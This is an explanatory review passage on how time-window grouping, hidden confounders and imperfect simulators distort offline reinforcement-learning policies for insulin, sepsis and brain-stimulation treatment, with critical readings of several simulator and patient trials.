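A randomised trial called VASSPR can test whether starting vasopressin earlier helps patients. Its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* has hospitals alternate between two strategies, starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Because the trial assigns the strategy to the hospital, a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient can't determine the patient's group. The trial tests fixed thresholds, so a benefit from starting early would support OVISS's advice to start earlier, but it wouldn't show that OVISS's hour-by-hour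 policy is better than a simple rule.

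## Simulated patients: what errors of timing do to a treatment policy

Ji and colleagues suspected that the AI Clinician's four-hour intervals had distorted its model of patients' stays. Hospital records can't show whether such a distortion leads to worse treatment, because the clinicians who treated those patients weren't following the policy. With simulated patients, researchers can train one policy on records with the true times and another on the same records grouped into intervals, then test both on the same simulated patients.

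### How grouping reverses cause and effect

For example, a patient on an insulin infusion might need to keep their blood glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L. It is 7 at 8:30 and 8 at 9:30, then jumps to 14 at 10:20. At 10:40 the nurse raises the insulin from 1 to 4 units an hour. The glucose falls to 10 at 11:30 and to 3.4, which is too low, at 12:50. The nurse stops the insulin at 13:00, and by 13:40 the glucose is back to 6.

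A researcher then divides this record into two-hour windows, averages the glucose and the insulin rate in each, and pairs each window's insulin with the previous window's glucose.

| Window | Glucose before (state) | Insulin per hour (action) | Glucose after (next state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–12:00 | 7.5 | 3 units | 12.0 |
| 12:00–14:00 | 12.0 | 2 units | 4.7 |

In the first row, three units of insulin an hour seem to have raised a normal glucose to 12. In the second, a smaller dose seems to have brought it back into the target range. An algorithm trained on many such rows could learn to give less insulin when glucose is high. Averaging also hides the low reading of 3.4 in a mean of 4.7, and records an hour at 4 units followed by an hour with none as "2 units".

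Taking the state from the same window as the action would instead train the policy on a partial result of the treatment, information that isn't available when the dose is chosen. The state for 10:00–12:00 would be 12, the average of 14 and 10, but the reading of 10 came after the nurse had raised the dose. Frost and colleagues cite a study of sepsis data, *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), for this problem, called look-ahead bias. The recommended fix is to use the previous window, but that scheme produces the reversals.

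The earlier figure, that grouping reverses more than 70 per cent of such pairs, comes from the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Frost and colleagues looked for high readings followed within four hours by an increase in insulin (39,342 pairs) and low readings followed by a reduction or a stop (2,049 pairs). They counted a pair as reversed if both events fell in the same window, and more than 70 per cent were reversed even with one-hour windows.

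The figure is so high because nurses react quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading. If the windows start at arbitrary times, two events 14 minutes apart have a 77 per cent chance (46/60) of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94 per cent chance of falling in the same four-hour window. Some of the adjustments may have had other causes, since Frost and colleagues identified the pairs only by glucose thresholds and timing. But a method that reverses most of the clearest examples of staff responding to a patient is a poor way to learn the effects of those responses.

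### The insulin trial

Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US drug regulator accepts in place of animal studies for some insulin-dosing systems. They used 18 virtual patients for training, six for validation and six for the final test, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children among the 30. The policy's inputs are the patient's glucose, current insulin rate, recent carbohydrate intake and the time of day, and its output is the new insulin rate. A run lasts 48 hours but ends early if glucose becomes extremely low or high.

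The policy earns the highest reward, 51 points per ten-minute step, at a glucose of about 6.2 mmol/L. At 16.7 mmol/L it loses about 17 points per step. If a run ends early, it loses 10,000 points, as much as it would earn in 33 hours of ideal readings.

In place of a doctor, Frost and colleagues used a policy that had learned by trial and error in the simulator. They stopped its training at 70 to 80 per cent of its best performance, so that the offline methods had something to improve on. It made decisions at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours, and produced 10 million ten-minute steps of data. They prepared these data in four ways:

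- unprocessed, with the true time of each decision
- interpolated, so that a dose held for an hour counts as six separate ten-minute decisions
- grouped into two-hour windows
- grouped into four-hour windows

Behaviour cloning, IQL and CQL each had 50 training runs on each version of the data. IQL and CQL did best on the unprocessed data, where they clearly outperformed the policy that had produced the records. Scores were lower with interpolation, lower still with two-hour windows and lowest with four-hour windows. With four-hour windows, every method did worse than the original policy and up to 60 per cent worse than it had with unprocessed data. Among the policies trained on altered data, only IQL with interpolation outperformed the original policy, and only slightly.

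Under cloned policies, glucose often became so extreme that the run ended early, and with grouped data this happened in nearly every run. Cloning uses neither rewards nor next states, so a wrong estimate of insulin's effect can't be the cause. More likely, the policies learned from averaged doses paired with glucose readings that the doses weren't given in response to.

The interpolated data contain no reversals but still did harm. A policy trained on them learns to act as if the dose can change every ten minutes, so it may choose one that becomes dangerous if it runs for two hours. That doesn't explain why results were also disappointing in a version of the simulator where the policies could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect compounding mistakes, since twelve decisions in two hours give a policy more chances to err than one. The policies may also have learned to copy the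 previous action, the shortcut described earlier for driving. They could see the current rate, and because the average dose lasted 65 minutes, about 85 per cent of the ten-minute "decisions" in the data only continued the last one.

The policies had to act either every ten minutes or at irregular intervals of up to two hours, so a policy trained on data grouped into four-hour windows never acted on a four-hour schedule. Part of its poor score may come from this mismatch rather than from false records. A hospital could run such a policy every four hours, but it would then react slowly to a sudden change.

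### Why the evaluation missed the damage

Before testing the policies on the simulated patients, Frost and colleagues estimated their performance from the records, as a hospital would have to. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a value function for one fixed policy π. For each record, the estimate Q(s, a) moves towards the target

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

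where Δt is the time until the next decision. Q-learning would use the highest value in the next state. Fitted Q-evaluation instead uses the average value of the actions that π would choose there. After many passes through the data, the average Q of the policy's choices in the patients' starting states is the predicted total reward. Unlike importance sampling, the method doesn't need patients whose whole treatment matches the policy.

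Fitted Q-evaluation needs correct records. In the second row of the table above, a reduced dose at a glucose of 12 leads to a glucose of 4.7. A policy trained on this row learns to reduce the dose, and fitted Q-evaluation assigns that choice a high value because it uses the same row to estimate the result. Starting the evaluation from patients who weren't in the training data, as Frost and colleagues did, doesn't help, because the value function still comes from the grouped records.

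Policies trained on grouped data at best matched the policy that produced the records, but their predicted rewards were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the rewards they achieved. Predictions were fairly accurate with both unprocessed and interpolated data, so a developer would at least have learned that the policies trained on interpolated data were mediocre. Grouping is worse because it harms the policy and also makes the test overestimate it.

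### Keeping the true intervals

The remedy that Frost and colleagues recommend is to leave the times alone and use a semi-Markov decision process, a framework in which the time between decisions can vary. The reward for a decision is the discounted sum of everything the patient earns until the next one:

$$r=\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta t-1}\gamma^{i}p_{i+1}$$

Here p is the reward for each ten-minute step, and Δt is the number of steps. The discount factor for the next state's value is then γ^Δt instead of γ. If γ is 0.99 and the next state is worth 100, that state adds 98 to the value of a dose that lasts 20 minutes and 88.6 to the value of one that lasts two hours.

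The policy chooses each dose without information on how long it will run, so its value estimates average over the intervals in the data. A high dose that works well for 20 minutes but causes a severe low after two hours gets a low value if long intervals are common. With fixed windows, the value estimates don't reflect this risk.

The mathematics is not new, but medical researchers rarely use it. In Frost and colleagues' review of 50 studies, 43 resampled their data. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one, on the blood thinner warfarin, modelled the intervals.

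Frost and colleagues list several limits. The simulated patient has few measurements, so grouping may destroy a larger share of the useful information than it would in hospital data. They tested only methods that learn without a model of the patient, whereas the AI Clinician uses one. They also tested irregularly timed decisions but not irregularly timed measurements, since the simulator supplies a glucose reading every ten minutes.

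The intervals were also random and did not depend on the patient's condition. Hospital staff return sooner to a patient who is getting worse, so real intervals contain information about the patient. Grouping would discard that information and could do more damage than it did in the trial. But an algorithm that keeps the true intervals may run into the problem Agniel and colleagues measured, where the timing of a test reflects a doctor's unrecorded worry.

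### Shorter steps in sepsis records

Most sepsis studies have copied the AI Clinician's four-hour step. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compares steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The method, batch-constrained Q-learning, chooses only among treatments that doctors are reasonably likely to give in the patient's state. To compare the policies fairly, the study also tests each one on data with the other step sizes, for example by turning one four-hour decision into four identical hourly ones.

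The reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, so each score is roughly the estimated survival rate in percent. The doctors' score was 94.1. The table shows results for the more stable of the study's two versions of the method, evaluated by weighted importance sampling.

| Step in training | Tested on 1-hour data | 2-hour data | 4-hour data | 8-hour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
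| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

The table only weakly supports the study's conclusion that steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. Most of the 95 per cent intervals extend about two points either way, and the highest score, 97.6, came from a policy with four-hour steps whose estimate had an effective sample size of only 26. The ranking of the step lengths also changes from column to column.

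Shortening the step to avoid reversals makes estimates from importance sampling less reliable, because it divides each stay into more decisions. This lowered the effective sample size from above 300 on the eight-hour data to at most 50 on the hourly data. Longer steps give estimates that look more reliable but rest on more distorted records. All 16 scores also come from grouped data, so given Frost and colleagues' result, small differences between them are weak evidence of which policy would keep more patients alive.

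### A sepsis simulator with hidden information

Evaluation can also fail when the times are correct. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, trained a policy on records from a simulated sepsis ward. The policy relied on dangerous assumptions, yet off-policy evaluation overestimated its performance. According to Riachi and colleagues, the records lacked some factors that influenced both treatment and outcome, and the model trained on them wrongly predicted that patients would go home under the new policy.

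Oberst and Sontag examine individual patients instead of the average. For each recorded patient, their method infers chance events that would explain what happened, keeps those events fixed and simulates the stay again with the policy's treatments. Doctors can then read the notes of the patients whose predicted outcome differs most from the real one. If the model predicts that a dying patient would have gone home under the policy, the notes may show why that is impossible.

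The replay needs an assumption that no data can test. In an example adapted from theirs, a patient on treatment A stays in intensive care. The two treatments have these chances:

| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 25% | 0% |
| Stays in intensive care | 25% | 25% |
| Death | 30% | 25% |
| Discharge | 20% | 50% |

Two models fit these figures perfectly, but one implies that this patient would have died on treatment B and the other implies discharge. Oberst and Sontag rule out the first by assuming counterfactual stability. Under this condition, switching to B shouldn't turn a stay in hospital into a death, because B lowers the chance of death and doesn't change the chance of staying in hospital. The assumption is sensible, but a replay that depends on it can only help select which notes to read, not establish what would have happened to the patient.

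### Simulators built from hospital records

A simulator lets researchers run a harmful policy and see the true result, but its patients have only the complications that its developers programmed. Only real records showed that staff react within minutes of a high reading.

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two by building simulated patients from MIMIC-III. They train a separate neural network on each patient's record, guided by simplified equations of physiology. Given the current state, a treatment and a length of time, the network predicts the state at the end of that time. A policy can therefore act after 20 minutes or five hours, and the stay doesn't have to be divided into windows. With adaptive timing, the policy also chooses how long to wait before its next decision, whereas in the insulin trial the interval was set at random.

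The table gives results for one method on 70 simulated sepsis patients. SOFA is a score for organ failure (lower is better). Lactate is safe below 4 mmol/L. Each policy was trained on a model of either the test patient, a group of similar patients or the whole population.

| Training model | Timing | Average SOFA | SOFA at 96 hours | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test patient | Fixed | 6.41 | 5.63 | 97.5% |
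| Test patient | Adaptive | 6.20 | 5.87 | 96.0% |
| Similar patients | Fixed | 7.23 | 6.61 | 91.5% |
| Similar patients | Adaptive | 7.16 | 6.55 | 88.4% |
| Population | Fixed | 7.96 | 7.34 | 89.2% |
| Population | Adaptive | 7.45 | 7.28 | 89.4% |

Adaptive timing lowered the average SOFA score slightly in all three cases, but didn't consistently improve the final score or the time with safe lactate. Each policy comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training on the test patient's own model made a larger difference, but a hospital couldn't do this for a new patient because the patient's record doesn't exist yet.

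Wang and colleagues also trained offline policies on records that a well-trained policy had generated in the simulator. These records had no false entries, yet on ten test patients the offline policies did worse than the policy that generated the records. The generating policy's final SOFA score was 5.16, against 5.82 for a pessimistic method and 7.81 for a deep Q-network without pessimism, even when both trained on the test patient's own data. In the insulin trial, offline methods beat the original policy, but Frost and colleagues had deliberately left that policy suboptimal.

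How far such results can be trusted depends on how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones. For one patient shown as typical, the normalised prediction error was 0.31 with the patient's own model and 0.85 with the population model. If the error was normalised in the usual way, always predicting the average would give about 1. The model with the 0.31 error had already been trained on the patient's whole record.

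A patient's record also contains only the treatments that the patient received, so the simulator has to predict the effects of any other treatment from its simplified equations and the network's extrapolations. Errors in the record also carry over into the simulator. In the insulin trial, the false data affected only the training, and the simulated patients still responded correctly. But in a simulator built from records that omit most boluses of noradrenaline, like those in Raimann and colleagues' study, a simulated patient's blood pressure could rise without the drug, and a policy that withheld it would get a good score.

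## Trials with clinicians and patients

A policy can act without supervision in a simulator, but in trials with patients, doctors approve the doses or watch the sessions. The results of these trials therefore depend on the supervision as well as on the policy.

Three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed tested their policies on people. In one, the policy adjusted insulin for hospital patients, and in another it controlled brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The third, by Fan and colleagues (2026), was a small feasibility study of a digital treatment for urinary incontinence after prostate surgery. All three policies learned from local data, while most of the others learned from public databases such as MIMIC-III. Local data can reduce distribution shift, because the training records and the live readings may come from the same wards.

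### Insulin for 16 hospital patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. They first trained a model to predict how a patient's glucose responds to insulin, then trained a policy on both recorded stays and stays simulated by the model. The training also penalised the policy for departing from the doctors' doses, which limits how much errors in the model can affect the policy.

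The data had several possible sources of error. The glucose model's predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L, in patients whose target range was 3.9 to 10. If it predicted a safe 5.5, the true value could be 3.4, which is too low. The reward was −1 for any reading below 3.9, so it didn't distinguish a slightly low reading from a life-threatening one.

A language model extracted symptoms from the doctors' notes. It scored 94.5 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly extracted symptoms, but the 1,000 samples used to test it came from its training set, so it may be less accurate on new notes.

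Wang and colleagues also divided each day into seven periods based on meals and bedtime. These periods probably reverse cause and effect less often than fixed four-hour periods do, because staff tend to measure glucose and give insulin around meals.

Before the trial, Wang and colleagues compared the policy with 15 doctors on the records of 40 patients. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses. The policy's doses differed from these by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. The policy's doses were therefore close to expert practice, but this comparison doesn't show that they gave patients better glucose control. Wang and colleagues also reported that glucose control was best when the doses given were close to the recommended ones. This is weak evidence that the recommendations improve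 control, because Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for mortality when the recommended doses were random.

They tested the system with random noise and missing readings as well. Such tests don't cover a glucose meter that always reads high.

The trial had 16 patients and no control group. For up to five days, the policy recommended insulin doses and a doctor confirmed or rejected them twice a day. The table compares the first and last 24 hours.

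| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose, finger-prick tests | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
| Time between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had a severe low that required treatment. But if each patient's true risk were 10 per cent, a trial of 16 patients would still have no cases about 19 per cent of the time.

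Glucose would probably have improved even without the policy. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, they ate standard meals, and specialists adjusted their treatment. Without a control group, the trial can't separate the policy's effect from the effect of this care.

The doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations. At two decisions a day for five days, 16 patients would need 160 decisions, so the doctors would have rejected about 16 recommendations. If false training records had led the policy to recommend a few dangerous doses, and the doctors had rejected them, the patients' results would look just as good. The rejected doses would therefore be better evidence of errors in the training data than the patients' average glucose.

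Frequent measurement may also have masked errors in the policy. Staff tested glucose seven times a day, so a policy that gave slightly too much insulin would soon receive a lower reading and could reduce the next dose. This protects patients, but it means a policy can control glucose fairly well even if it has misjudged how strongly insulin acts. The same kind of error could do much more harm in sepsis, where a wrong decision may be irreversible.

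The trial didn't test the policy on the kinds of patients scarcest in its training data either, because it excluded people with ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), people awaiting surgery and pregnant women.

Doctors may also become less critical as they get used to a system. In an earlier study with 20 patients, specialists reviewed 40 of the policy's treatment plans and repeated the review at least two weeks later. The adoption rate was higher the second time, at 77.5 per cent, which Wang and colleagues interpret as growing trust. If doctors' trust grows faster than the evidence that the advice is good, they may catch fewer of its errors.

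### Brain stimulation for four patients

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from an implanted device. Approved devices in the United States used a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as speech problems. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, trained policies to adjust the strength every two seconds.

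The state consists of the last ten measurements of beta activity, a brain signal that tends to be stronger when the disease is poorly controlled. The action, a, is the strength as a fraction of the patient's usual setting. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-0.3a & \text{if beta activity is below a threshold}\\ -1-0.3a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If beta activity stays low, reducing the strength from 100 to 60 per cent improves the reward from −0.3 to −0.18. If the reduction lets beta activity rise above the threshold, the reward falls to −1.18.

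At first there were no suitable records, so Gao and colleagues collected some by setting the stimulation strength at random, above a minimum chosen for the patient's safety and comfort. Random settings avoid the confounding in the sepsis data, because a patient who looks worse is no more likely to get strong stimulation. But the records don't cover strengths below the minimum.

At each monthly visit, Gao and colleagues then tested two to four policies in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, and between visits they retrained the policies on all the patient's data. If a policy overestimated the value of a certain strength, testing at the next visit would show the true result and retraining could correct the estimate. Levine and colleagues had ruled out running partly trained policies on patients, but here the sessions were short, clinicians supervised them closely and the strength could never exceed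 the usual setting.

Each patient spent 3 to 4.5 hours under the learned policies. Three hours include 5,400 decisions, but these come from a few visits and may include little variation in medication or activity, so Gao and colleagues varied these factors before and during the tests. They didn't pool data between patients, whose symptoms differed.

The policies used 20 to 55 per cent less stimulation energy than the fixed setting. Some saving was almost certain, because the policies could choose only the usual strength or less. Symptom control matters more, and most comparisons of beta activity, hand movement, tremor and patients' ratings found no significant difference from the fixed setting. Gao and colleagues conclude that the policies were no worse, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish this. Each patient had roughly 5 to 29 sessions at the fixed setting, depending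 on session length, so the tests could have missed a moderate loss of control.

Beta activity reflects the severity of the disease only in some patients. In others, a policy could earn a high reward while the tremor got worse. The trial had a good way to detect such a wrong reward, because the hand test, the smartwatch's tremor readings and the patient's own rating were not part of the reward used in training.

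Gao and colleagues also compared predictions from old records with results in patients, which the sepsis studies could not do. For each patient, they trained a model on past sessions and used it to predict the total reward of six policies. The model generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did. The test was small, with only six policies per patient, and it covered sessions lasting minutes, not outcomes months later.

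### Intensive-care doctors and the AI Clinician

Both patient trials relied on clinicians to prevent harm. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* examined how clinicians respond to a policy's advice. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician using newer records and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system: 15 senior doctors, three doctors in specialist training and six advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions.

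Each participant thought aloud while deciding whether to change the fluids and vasopressors given to four real patients from the database. They saw no advice for the first patient and a different display of the advice for each of the other three. The researchers chose moments when the AI Clinician disagreed with what most doctors had done.

| Response to the advice | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Decisions the advice didn't influence |
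|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| Negotiated, accepting some parts | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Accepted or rejected it as a whole | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Always accepted at least part | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Those who ignored the advice were usually confident in their own assessment. Those who negotiated might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose or delay one of the treatments. They were more willing to accept unexpected advice when the patient seemed stable. The three who accepted or rejected the advice as a whole deferred to it when they were unsure. The two who always accepted some of the advice often pointed out that it was based on objective data. Seniority didn't explain the differences, and these two were both senior doctors.

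The clinicians did notice some effects of how the data had been prepared. The AI Clinician's middle fluid level was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Guidelines suggest about 30 millilitres per kilogram for septic patients with low blood pressure, or 2,100 millilitres for someone weighing 70 kilograms. The middle level was probably so low because patients received little fluid in most of the four-hour intervals in the records. Several clinicians also objected to committing to a risky treatment for four hours, when they would normally check its effect after one or two.

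These errors were easy to catch because the advice looked wrong, whereas a plausible dose based on false survival records would be harder to notice. The study can't measure how many errors clinicians would catch, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. Participants may even have been mistaken in some objections, such as dismissing early vasopressors as contrary to their training, since some evidence supports giving them early.

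The explanations were of limited help. One display listed the measurements that had most influenced the patient's assignment to a cluster. It raised clinicians' ratings of the advice and their confidence, but it didn't explain why the policy preferred a treatment, so it couldn't expose an error in the recorded outcomes. Another display compared five treatments and used colour to show how often doctors had chosen each. This could warn clinicians that a high value rested on few records, like the recommendation based on six patients that Ji and colleagues found. Without such a warning, clinicians may not know when to be more careful, since participants tended to keep the same level of trust or scepticism whatever kind of patient they were treating.

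Clinicians at the bedside can check a recommendation in other ways. Eleven participants wanted more information, for example from an ultrasound scan or from raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. Such checks can reveal errors in the policy's information about the patient's current condition, but not errors in its training data.

Partial acceptance also makes a trial harder to interpret. If a doctor gives the recommended fluids but delays the vasopressor, the outcome results from a treatment that neither the policy nor the doctor would have chosen alone. A trial that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would lose this information.

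### Apps that learn during use

Some health apps keep updating their policies with data from their users. *HeartSteps* sends messages encouraging people to walk, and *Oralytics* sends messages encouraging them to brush their teeth. A message that doesn't work does little harm, so these apps can try different messages in a way that a sepsis policy can't try different treatments. But each person provides only a few observations a day, so designers start from data collected in earlier studies, pool data across users and use models with few parameters.

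Suppose an app has sent one kind of reminder to a user on ten days, and the user took their medicine on nine of them. Among other users, the rate after this reminder is 70 per cent. A simple way to combine the two is

$$\hat p=\frac{n\bar y+km}{n+k}$$

where n is the number of days, ȳ is the user's own rate, m is the rate among others, and k sets how many days of evidence the others' rate is worth. With k at 20, the estimate is (9 + 14)/30, or 77 per cent. This stops the app from reading too much into ten days. After 100 days at the same personal rate, it rises to 87 per cent.

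If faulty sensors in the earlier study had missed half the doses, m would be 35 per cent instead of 70, and the estimate would be 53 per cent after ten days and 81 per cent after 100. The false data matter less as correct observations accumulate, but a purely offline policy never gets those observations. When live data are pooled across users, one user's faulty sensor can also affect the messages that others receive.

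*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* describes a trial of personalized messages for people with diabetes. Electronic pill bottles tracked whether participants took their medicine. Both the treatment and control groups had the bottles, because the bottles themselves may have encouraged people to take it. This is stronger evidence than the insulin trial, which had no control group. The trial was designed to detect a 10 per cent difference in adherence, but adherence varied more than expected. If the standard deviation is 1.5 times as large as planned, a trial needs 2.25 times as many people to detect the same difference.

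Faults that occur during use need a quick response. If a pill bottle's battery dies, the record may show that the user has stopped taking the medicine, and the app may wrongly learn that its latest messages don't work. Monitoring can flag a long run of zeros or a missing data transfer. Until someone fixes the fault, a fallback rule can, for example, have the app send messages on a fixed schedule and leave the suspect data out of training. Monitoring works best for missing or impossible values. But if someone opens the bottle without taking a pill, the record looks normal and the app gets a false reward.
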